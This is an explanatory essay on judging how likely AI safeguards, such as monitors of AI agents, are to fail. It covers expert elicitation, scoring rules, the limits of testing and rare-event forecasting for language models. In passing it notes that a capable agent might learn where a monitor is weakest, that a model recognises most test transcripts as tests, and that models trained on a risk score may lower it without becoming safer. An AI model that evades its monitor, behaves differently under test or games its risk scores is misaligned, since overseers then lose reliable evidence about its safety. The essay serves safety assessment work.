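# Estimating whether AI safeguards work: expert elicitation, calibration and small probabilities

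## What does it mean to say that a safeguard probably works?

An AI safeguard is a measure for preventing, detecting or containing harm from an AI system. It may confine the system to a restricted environment, or monitor what the system does and raise an alarm. Developers usually use several safeguards in series, each called a safeguard layer. They can test a layer under staged conditions, but often not in the situations that matter most, because those are rare, dangerous or still in the future. When they can't, someone has to judge how likely the layer is to fail.

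Engineers and scientists in other fields met the same difficulty long ago and turned to expert elicitation, a formal, documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the practice in 1975, and found large differences between its experts. Some such disagreements are about the facts. Others arise because people use the same words for different probabilities, as they easily can when they say "the safeguard probably works".

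### One monitor, several probabilities

In a hypothetical example, a monitor reviews every action taken by an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. The developer tested the monitor by staging 3,000 harmful actions, and it flagged all of them.

In the narrowest sense, whether a monitor works depends on the chance that it lets a harmful action through when the agent attempts one. Engineers call this miss probability the probability of failure on demand. A manager deciding whether to deploy the agent wants a different figure, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through in a year. That figure also depends on how often the agent attempts harm, which staged tests can't measure because the testers supply the attempts themselves. A third figure is the chance that a miss leads to serious harm, since another layer may stop the action or the action may do little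 damage.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) bases its definition of risk on the same separation. A risk analysis, in this definition, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance.

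Which figure to quote depends partly on how often the safeguard has to act. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that if a safeguard seldom has to act, engineers want the probability that it is in a failed state when a demand comes. If it has to act often, they want to know how often it fails. The suggested dividing line in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, is one demand a year. A monitor that faces a thousand harmful attempts a year is far above that threshold, so its miss probability alone is not much use to the manager.

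Getting from one figure to the other takes a line of algebra. If the miss probability is p, the monitor catches a given attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it catches all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Miss probability per attempt | 100 attempts a year | 1,000 attempts a year | 10,000 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
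| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to an agent's own work. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps. A developer can also use the formula to calculate how reliable a safeguard must be. If they expect 1,000 attempts in a year and want the chance of any miss to stay below 1%, they need a miss probability of about 0.001% per attempt, or one in 100,000.

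A monitor with a miss probability of 1% is much riskier than one with 0.01%, though both figures sound safe. At 1,000 attempts a year, the first lets through ten harmful actions in an average year, so its owner has to treat misses as routine and pay for further layers of protection. The second lets one through every ten years or so. If one miss in fifty leads to serious harm, the yearly chance of serious harm is about 18% with the first monitor and 0.2% with the second. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only together with its costs and benefits, but it is hard to think of benefits that would justify treating these two systems alike. The likelihood words in AI developers' risk reports can easily cover both figures, and so can a clean test record. A monitor with a miss probability of 0.01% would pass 3,000 tests without a miss about three times in four.

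The number of occasions can be very large. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically evaluate a language model on hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. Their version of the formula gives each query its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

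An average can hide the dangerous cases. If 999 of 1,000 harmful attempts each have a 0.001% chance of being missed and the other has a 50% chance, the average is about 0.05%. Putting that average into the simple formula gives a 40% chance of at least one miss. The true chance is slightly over 50%, and nearly all of it comes from the attempt with the 50% chance.

The assumption that misses are independent is the other weak point. Agents' errors tend to cluster; *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake. A monitor's misses may cluster too. In the extreme case, the monitor either has a hidden flaw that makes it miss every attempt this year or has no flaw and catches them all, and nobody knows which. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the miss probability is 1% per attempt and the chance of at least one miss in the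 year is also 1%, far below the figure in the table. But if the flaw is there, all 1,000 attempts get through. Clustering therefore lowers the chance of having any misses in a year but means many more of them when they occur.

How much a test shows also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task with several stages. In one of their examples, the agent fails all ten trials at each of four stages. The evaluator wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the task within a given number of attempts. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the results support that claim for up to 169 attempts by an analytic bound, or 185 by a computer-assisted one. If the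 agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10.

### Frequency and degree of belief

These figures are not all the same kind of probability. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) distinguishes physical probability, which applies to systems in the world regardless of what anyone thinks, from an agent's degree of belief and from the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. For a safeguard, the most important distinction is between long-run frequency and degree of belief.

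If testers could run the monitor against millions of harmful attempts, the share it missed would be a frequency, and it would not depend on anyone's opinion. But a frequency describes a class of cases, and every case belongs to many classes. Hájek's example is his own chance of living to 80, which differs according to whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or male non-smokers. Likewise, an attempt on the monitor could be counted among staged attempts, attempts by this version of the agent, or attempts during long unsupervised tasks, and the miss rate may differ in each class. The mathematician Richard von Mises, a strict frequentist, accepted that single cases therefore have no probability, writing that the probability of death of one particular person "has no meaning at all for us".

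On that view, nobody could speak of the chance that this monitor will miss something in its first year, because there will be only one first year. Yet the manager has to decide. Kaplan and Garrick resolved the dispute by giving the two ideas different names. They called the result of repeated trials "frequency" and used "probability" only for a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. They explained the measure with a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632, even for a one-off event, means the confidence a blindfolded person would have that the coupon they are about to draw is numbered 632 or less. Similarly, a probability of 0.01% means the confidence that they would draw one particular coupon out of 10,000.

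We can also define a person's degree of belief in an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone whose prices break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a person can obey every rule of probability and still believe absurd things. Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the subjective view, wanted a stricter standard. He held that if someone habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome, the best degree of belief for them to have in that judgment is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome.

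### Being unsure about a frequency

The two ideas can be combined, because a person can hold beliefs about an unknown frequency. Kaplan and Garrick asked what share of heads a coin would show in 10,000 tosses. Nobody knows this frequency before the tosses, but a person can spread their belief over its possible values. They can do the same for the monitor's miss probability, which is also a frequency and which nobody has measured in the conditions of use.

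Experts usually express such a belief as quantiles, values that the unknown quantity has a stated chance of falling below. Colson and Cooke describe the common format of 5%, 50% and 95%. An expert might give 0.005%, 0.05% and 0.5% for the monitor's miss probability. This means she thinks it is equally likely to be above or below 0.05%, and is 90% sure it is between 0.005% and 0.5%. Safety engineers can also use "95% confidence" to express a degree of belief. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reviews a Bayesian approach in which the confidence is the assessor's own probability, after the tests, that the failure rate is below the stated bound.

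With 1,000 independent attempts in a year, her three values imply chances of about 5%, 39% and 99% that the monitor misses at least one. Although the values are all small, by giving that range she comes close to saying that she doesn't know whether the monitor will get through the year without a miss.

A single average can replace the range when estimating the chance of a miss on the very next attempt, but not over a year. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the miss probability is 0.01% and gives the other 10% to its being 1%. The average is about 0.11%. Putting that average into the formula for 1,000 attempts gives a 66% chance of at least one miss, but working out the two cases separately and weighting them gives 19%. The average misleads because the monitor's true miss probability is either much lower or much higher than 0.11%, and a year of use would probably show which.

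### Calibration, accuracy and informativeness

A belief can be judged by its accuracy, its informativeness and its calibration. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, illustrate this with a jar of 250 marbles. A guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230 because it is closer to the true number. A person may also give a range, such as being 90% confident that the number is between 240 and 260. A narrower range is more informative (Rae and Alexander use the word "certain"). A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their results, so over many jars, nine in ten of their 90% ranges should contain the true number. Likewise, about one in ten of the yes-or-no events to which they give a 10% chance should happen.

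People often fail this calibration check. In some studies reviewed in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019), as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. But the result of the check is uncertain when the sample is small. In an example from Colson and Cooke, an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, so about one true value should fall outside its range. If three do, the expert may have been unlucky, since a perfectly calibrated person would have three or more outside 7% of the time. The chance of five or more is 0.2%.

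A well-calibrated forecast can also be too vague to be useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run rate of rain every morning will be well calibrated but nearly useless to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Similarly, an expert who estimates that 5% to 10% of a population is exposed to a hazard tells the decision maker more than one who says 3% to 90%, provided that her ranges contain the true value as often as she claims. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the goal of forecasting as making forecasts as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated.

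### Scores that reward honesty

To compare forecasters, an analyst needs a way to score them. An obvious one is to give each forecaster the probability she assigned to whatever happened, but this can reward her for denying a risk she believes in. If she believes there is a 1% chance of a miss, she expects to score 0.9802 by saying 1% and 0.99 by saying 0%.

A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because a forecaster maximises her average score only by stating her true belief. (Gneiting and Raftery call such a rule "strictly proper".) The two best-known examples are the Brier score (1950) and the logarithmic score (1952 or earlier). Let q be the stated probability of an event, and let x be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

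Brier score: −(q − x)²

Logarithmic score: ln q if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it does not

If the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected Brier score is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to −(q − p)² − p(1 − p). Her report affects only the first term, which is largest when q equals p. Her expected logarithmic score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero at p and negative above it, so she again maximizes her expected score by reporting p.

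According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and another platform, Metaculus, uses the logarithmic score. Some authors reverse the signs so that lower scores are better, and others sum the Brier score over both outcomes, which doubles it.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters a good deal for rare events. Suppose the monitor misses an attempt. A forecaster who gave this a 1% chance gets a Brier score of −0.98, and one who gave it 0.01% gets −1.00, which is almost the same even though their forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. Over many attempts, a forecaster who says 0.01% when the truth is 1% loses an average of about 0.0001 per forecast under the Brier score, and one who says 1% when the truth is 0.01% loses the same amount. Under the logarithmic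 score, the average loss is 0.036 for the understatement and 0.009 for the overstatement, which suits a subject where false reassurance is the worse mistake. The logarithmic score is also minus infinity for a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong.

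## Why can testing not settle the question?

The monitor flagged all 3,000 harmful actions that the testers staged, but its miss probability could still be well above zero. Suppose that the tests are independent and that each staged action has the same chance p of getting through. A clean record of n tests then has probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier the monitor must have been, and statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

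(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the miss probability. For 3,000 tests it is 0.1%.

To keep the chance of any miss in a year of 1,000 attempts below 1%, the manager needs a miss probability of about 0.001% per attempt. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a miss, a hundred times as many as the developer ran. For 99% confidence, it takes about 460,000.

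If the monitor misses once during the tests, the testers would need about 470,000 tests instead of 300,000 to make the same claim. They would probably rather repair the monitor, but then they have a different monitor and the count starts again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

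### What the assessor believed beforehand

The 95% in this bound describes the method, which gives a limit below the true value at most one time in twenty. It isn't anyone's degree of belief about this monitor. To get a degree of belief, an assessor has to start with one, called a prior, and update it on the test results by Bayes' theorem. A simple prior treats all miss probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, her probability that p is below some bound b is then

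P(p < b) = 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1)

With 3,000 clean tests she is 95% sure that p is below 0.1%, so here the two approaches agree. She can also work out her chance of seeing m further attempts without a miss:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

This comes to 75% for the next 1,000 attempts, 50% for the next 3,000 and 23% for the next 10,000.

But hardly anyone who knows the monitor would start from that prior, and when the target is too low for the tests to verify, the choice of prior determines the answer. Suppose an assessor thinks the monitor either meets the target miss probability of 0.001% or has some higher one. The table gives her probability, after 3,000 tests without a miss, that the monitor meets the target.

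| Her probability before the tests | Alternative is 1% | Alternative is 0.1% | Alternative is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 68% | 13% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 95% | 57% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% | 92% |

The tests rule out a miss probability of 1%, whatever she believed before. But they hardly help her tell 0.001% from 0.01%, because a monitor with either value would probably have passed. In the last column, a sceptic and an optimist still disagree after seeing the test results.

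### The ultra-high reliability argument

Engineers faced an extreme form of this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing could not show that software met this requirement.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so someone testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure is far too little data for a good estimate.

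Littlewood and Strigini took the Bayesian route. They assumed that failures arrive at an unknown constant rate and used a prior meant to represent ignorance of that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A failure-free period therefore gives only even odds of another as long, so anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. They admitted that this prior was unrealistic, so they also asked what an observer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system had even odds of lasting a million. In their example, the observer had to give it a 46% chance beforehand, so the test added only four percentage points.

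Both papers examine possible ways around the problem. One method is to track how fast a program improves as its developers remove bugs, then project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs and found that the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Frequent bugs show up first, and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

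A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If a team's last ten systems all met their targets and we know nothing else about the team, the chance that the eleventh will miss its target is still one in twelve. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Running several versions side by side helps only to the extent that they don't fail together, and layers of safeguards have the same limitation. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all this evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but nowhere near one in a billion. One alternative was to require less reliability from the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told designers never to assume a probability of failure on demand below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

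An AI monitor with a target of one in 100,000 is a much easier case, because its developer can automate the staging of harmful actions and 300,000 tests may be feasible. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives only one input a month in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would take only 16 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But engineers then have to trust the software that runs the tests and the means of deciding whether each result was correct. For the monitor, somebody must be sure that every staged action really was harmful and that the alarms were responses to those actions. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit of one in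 10,000 or one in 100,000. They said that the failure probability testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and that if they were rewriting the paper they would say more about how confident anyone can be in a claim about that probability.

### When the claim itself may be wrong

A small doubt about a claim can matter more than the number claimed. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to specialists in dependable computing, gave an example. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, and that the other 10% turn out much worse, at one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model, who can't know which sort it is, faces a risk of up to

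0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This is ten thousand times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the certificate is wrong.

Likewise, if an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the monitor misses 1% of attempts, she must put the chance of a miss on the next attempt at about 0.1%, even if she otherwise expects the monitor to meet its target of 0.001%. Strigini's remedy is a "backup claim", a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one failed. If she can show that even a flawed monitor would miss no more than 0.1% of attempts, her estimate falls to about 0.01%. A record of use without surprises lowers it further, but the developer has to deploy the system to get that record.

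The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao drop this assumption. Their model has two unknowns: the miss probability x, and the probability λ that one miss follows directly on another. The chance of n clean tests is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

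If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, all the tests have the same result, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − x however many tests there are. The assessor states her beliefs about x and how strongly she suspects that results cluster. Salako and Zhao then search all the priors that fit those statements for the one that leaves her least confident, a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

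They applied it to three hypothetical assessors, who each gave clustering a 5% probability. At first, the assessors' confidence rose with each clean test, almost as it would have if the tests were independent. After more clean tests it levelled off, then fell towards zero.

A long run of clean tests can make an assessor less confident in a monitor. In a simplified example, she is 95% sure that the monitor's miss probability is 0.01% and that the tests are independent. She gives the other 5% to a bad case, in which the miss probability is 1% and the tests all come out the same way. After 3,000 clean tests, her probability for the bad case is 7%. After 30,000 it is 51%, and after 100,000 it is over 99.9%. Even a good monitor should have missed something by then, so a clean record suggests that the testing is faulty. The tests may be too easy, or the testers may not be noticing the misses.

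This is a worst case, and the gap between the two methods seems to narrow if the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults. But it is still a good reason to spend part of a testing budget on checking the tests.

### Why AI systems make it harder

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another. Suppose 1% of real attempts to get past the monitor are of a kind the testers never tried, and the monitor misses half of these. Its miss probability is then at least 0.5%, five times the upper limit that 3,000 tests without a miss appeared to set. Running more of the same tests would lower the calculated limit without changing the true probability.

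With AI systems, the test and operating environments can diverge for reasons that hardly arise with flight software. People who want to misuse a model can learn from their failures, and a capable agent might do the same, whereas the weather an aircraft meets doesn't adapt to its weaknesses. Their attempts would then concentrate on the cases the safeguard handles worst, so the average miss rate from staged tests would be too low. AI systems also change quickly. A record from one version of an agent and its monitor may not hold for the next, and Salako and Zhao's model can't represent the effect of an update.

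A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model transcripts and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. This doesn't prove that the model would have acted differently if it couldn't tell, but it makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

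Williams and colleagues proposed testing new models on real conversations instead. They removed the last reply from conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write another. When it did so, the new model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in real use. Over four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. One prediction for the latest model was too low by a factor of 21. For that model, the method did no better overall than assuming that its predecessor's rates would continue, though it did better for most of the behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. The method also can't measure the rates of very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in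 a simulation of one million.

### Extrapolating from common behaviour to rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues offer a partial solution. A test normally shows only whether the model misbehaved. But a model's responses vary between runs, so each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. Testers can measure or estimate that probability even if they have never seen the behaviour. Two queries that both passed may have probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred. Jones and colleagues look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases, and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

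They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores the share S of queries above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

With a and b fitted to the ten highest scores in the test set, the score that one query in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks the magnitude of ln p by a constant factor.

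For example, suppose that in a test set one query in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the probability is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries would have a warning of trouble before it occurred.

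Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. For the single most dangerous query, 72% of forecasts were that close across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, but a test record with no failures gives no lower limit on the risk on its own.

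The forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source and that nobody adapts to the model's defences. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, but going from a test set to billions of queries is a much larger increase. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave the method a harder test, using real user messages marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

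They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst results. If one message in a hundred million is of a dangerous kind, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion real messages will contain about a hundred. If a model's behaviour on common inputs gives no information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models so that their worst failures lay closer to the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

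Other recent work reduces the number of samples needed to measure rare events. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample responses from a copy of a model altered to misbehave more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, which gives the extrapolation better data to start from. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the probability that a request leads to misbehavior by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

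Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of less rare ones, as a chance of one in a thousand can be estimated as three successive chances of one in ten. Their method needs no access to a model's inner workings. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, save effort by concentrating on partial responses that seem to be heading towards the rare event. All of these methods give a probability for inputs that the tester chose. Eshra and colleagues, who generated their prompts artificially, state that their results do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

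### What is left for judgement

Suppose the monitor's developer runs 300,000 staged tests without a miss, checks the tests for faults, replays real work and finds that the extrapolated trend looks reassuring. Someone must still estimate what share of real attempts will be of a kind that no test included, and how often the monitor will miss them. If one real attempt in a thousand is of such a kind and the monitor misses half of those, the miss probability is at least 0.05%, fifty times the target, and the 300,000 clean tests have almost no bearing on it. Someone must also estimate how much of the test record will carry over to the next version of the agent, and how likely it is that the checks overlooked a fault in the tests. More testing can narrow some of these estimates, but for the rest the developer has to ask people for probabilities of events they may never have seen.

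## How do people go wrong when they judge rare events?

In its 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median expert said 6% and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5%.

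It then asked the graduates again, this time showing them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

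The new question changed both the response scale and the examples, so the result can't show which change affected the answers. A percentage scale encourages whole-number answers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. The "1 in X" scale has no such minimum. Pighin et al. (2023) also review evidence that people perceive a probability as larger when they read it as "1 in X". In one experiment, more people wanted a lottery ticket with a "1 in 27" chance than one with a 3.7% chance. Someone with a fixed level of worry might therefore choose a smaller probability on that scale. The examples may have helped people understand what a small probability is, or just given them low numbers to copy.

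The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described a further test in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When his team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have had no idea of the true figure, or they may have wanted to give a lower number than the list allowed. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed a way to test whether people's answers follow the examples or the scale. One group would see rare examples with percentages, and another would see common examples with "1 in X". The first group would give lower numbers if the answers followed the examples, and the second would if they followed the scale.

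### Would experts have done the same?

By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed, but asked how much smaller. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, their medians for extinction caused by AI would fall from 0.38% and 3% to about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. Both groups would then consider the risk tiny and would barely disagree.

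The response scale affects the probabilities that professionals in other fields give. Slovic and Monahan (1995), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, asked people to judge how likely a psychiatric patient was to harm someone. The answers depended strongly on the response scale, and forensic clinicians showed the same effect. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, repeated the test with summaries of real cases. Clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale offered more small values to choose from. Neither teaching clinicians how to make such judgments nor asking them for frequencies removed the effect.

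Avalanche forecasters have trouble with small probabilities too. European avalanche services rate danger on five levels, and the chance of triggering an avalanche should rise more steeply with each level. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 320 users of the Scottish service how likely a person crossing a large steep slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each level. The median answers were 5%, 22%, 50%, 70% and 90%, close to a straight line. Only 11% of users gave answers that rose by more each time. Professional forecasters also tended to overestimate the probabilities and to underestimate how much the risk grows between levels.

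These professionals' answers all moved by far less than a factor of 750,000, so the public survey is a poor guide to how far an expert's answer would move. But the evidence is good enough to rule out a percentage slider for judging the monitor. Ebert and colleagues' slider accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so an expert couldn't use it to distinguish a miss probability of 0.1% from one of 0.001%. A scale marked 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on would let her express the difference. It is less clear whether it would also make her more accurate, because the studies of clinicians show only that answers move with the scale.

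### Ignoring a risk and exaggerating it

People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) calls this a "Heisenberg effect" because measuring the belief changes it. Karger recalled an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist. When asked whether that meant zero, she said, "Maybe like 15%."

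The two errors can occur together. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) describes an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between losing 3 points for certain and taking a gamble. The gamble had a 15% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so both options lost 3 points on average. Participants chose as if the bad outcome were less likely than it was, yet overestimated its probability when asked for a number. A team that has never seen its monitor miss might likewise decide against a second layer of protection because it gives too little weight to a miss, even though its written estimate of the miss probability is too high.

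How bad an outcome is also affects how people judge its probability. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues note that people typically choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, but overestimate the probability of extreme ones. A miss that leads to a catastrophe is both rare and extreme, so it is hard to predict whether people will overestimate or underestimate its probability.

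Even practised forecasters sometimes give a probability of exactly zero. Across four of the tournament's questions about extinction, superforecasters made 25 of the 31 zero forecasts, according to figures in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. Some may have been rounding down. But for a safeguard, an estimate of zero means that no number of attempts could produce a miss, which hardly anyone believes. An analyst can ask anyone who answers zero whether they would give the same answer for a million attempts.

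Paying people for accuracy may reduce exaggeration. In a replication of the gambling experiment, participants who were paid for accurate estimates overestimated the rare event by less. But they could watch the event happen, and the experimenter knew its true probability. Nobody can promptly pay an expert for accurately estimating a monitor's miss rate, because the monitor may not miss anything for years.

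### Why random error pushes small estimates up

People's answers can overestimate a rare event's probability even when their beliefs are accurate. If someone believes the probability is 0.001%, a mistake in answering can make their answer too low by at most 0.001 percentage points, because a probability can't be negative, but too high by almost 100. Random mistakes therefore don't cancel out in the average. Suppose 100 experts all believe that a monitor's miss probability is 0.001%, but one misreads the question and answers 50%. The average answer is then about 0.5%, 500 times what they all believe.

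Random errors can also make estimates of rare events too high on average. Suppose all the experts believe a probability is 0.01%, but half write a number ten times too high and half write one ten times too low. Their answers, 0.1% and 0.001%, average about 0.05%, five times what they believe. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that adding random error to people's beliefs could reproduce the overestimation seen in experiments. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes the same effect in forecasting, where estimates can't go below 0%, and the reverse near 100%, where random error pulls high probabilities down.

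Random error may also arise in the brain before anyone writes down a number. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) reviews theories in which the brain stores probabilities imprecisely. An older and simpler description of the resulting distortion works with log-odds, λ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The judged probability p̂ then depends on the true probability p as follows:

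λ(p̂) = γλ(p) + β

If γ is below 1, judgments shrink towards the middle of the scale. With γ at 0.8 and β at zero, a true 1% becomes 2.5%, 0.1% becomes 0.4%, and 0.001% becomes 0.01%. The person overestimates rarer events by a larger factor.

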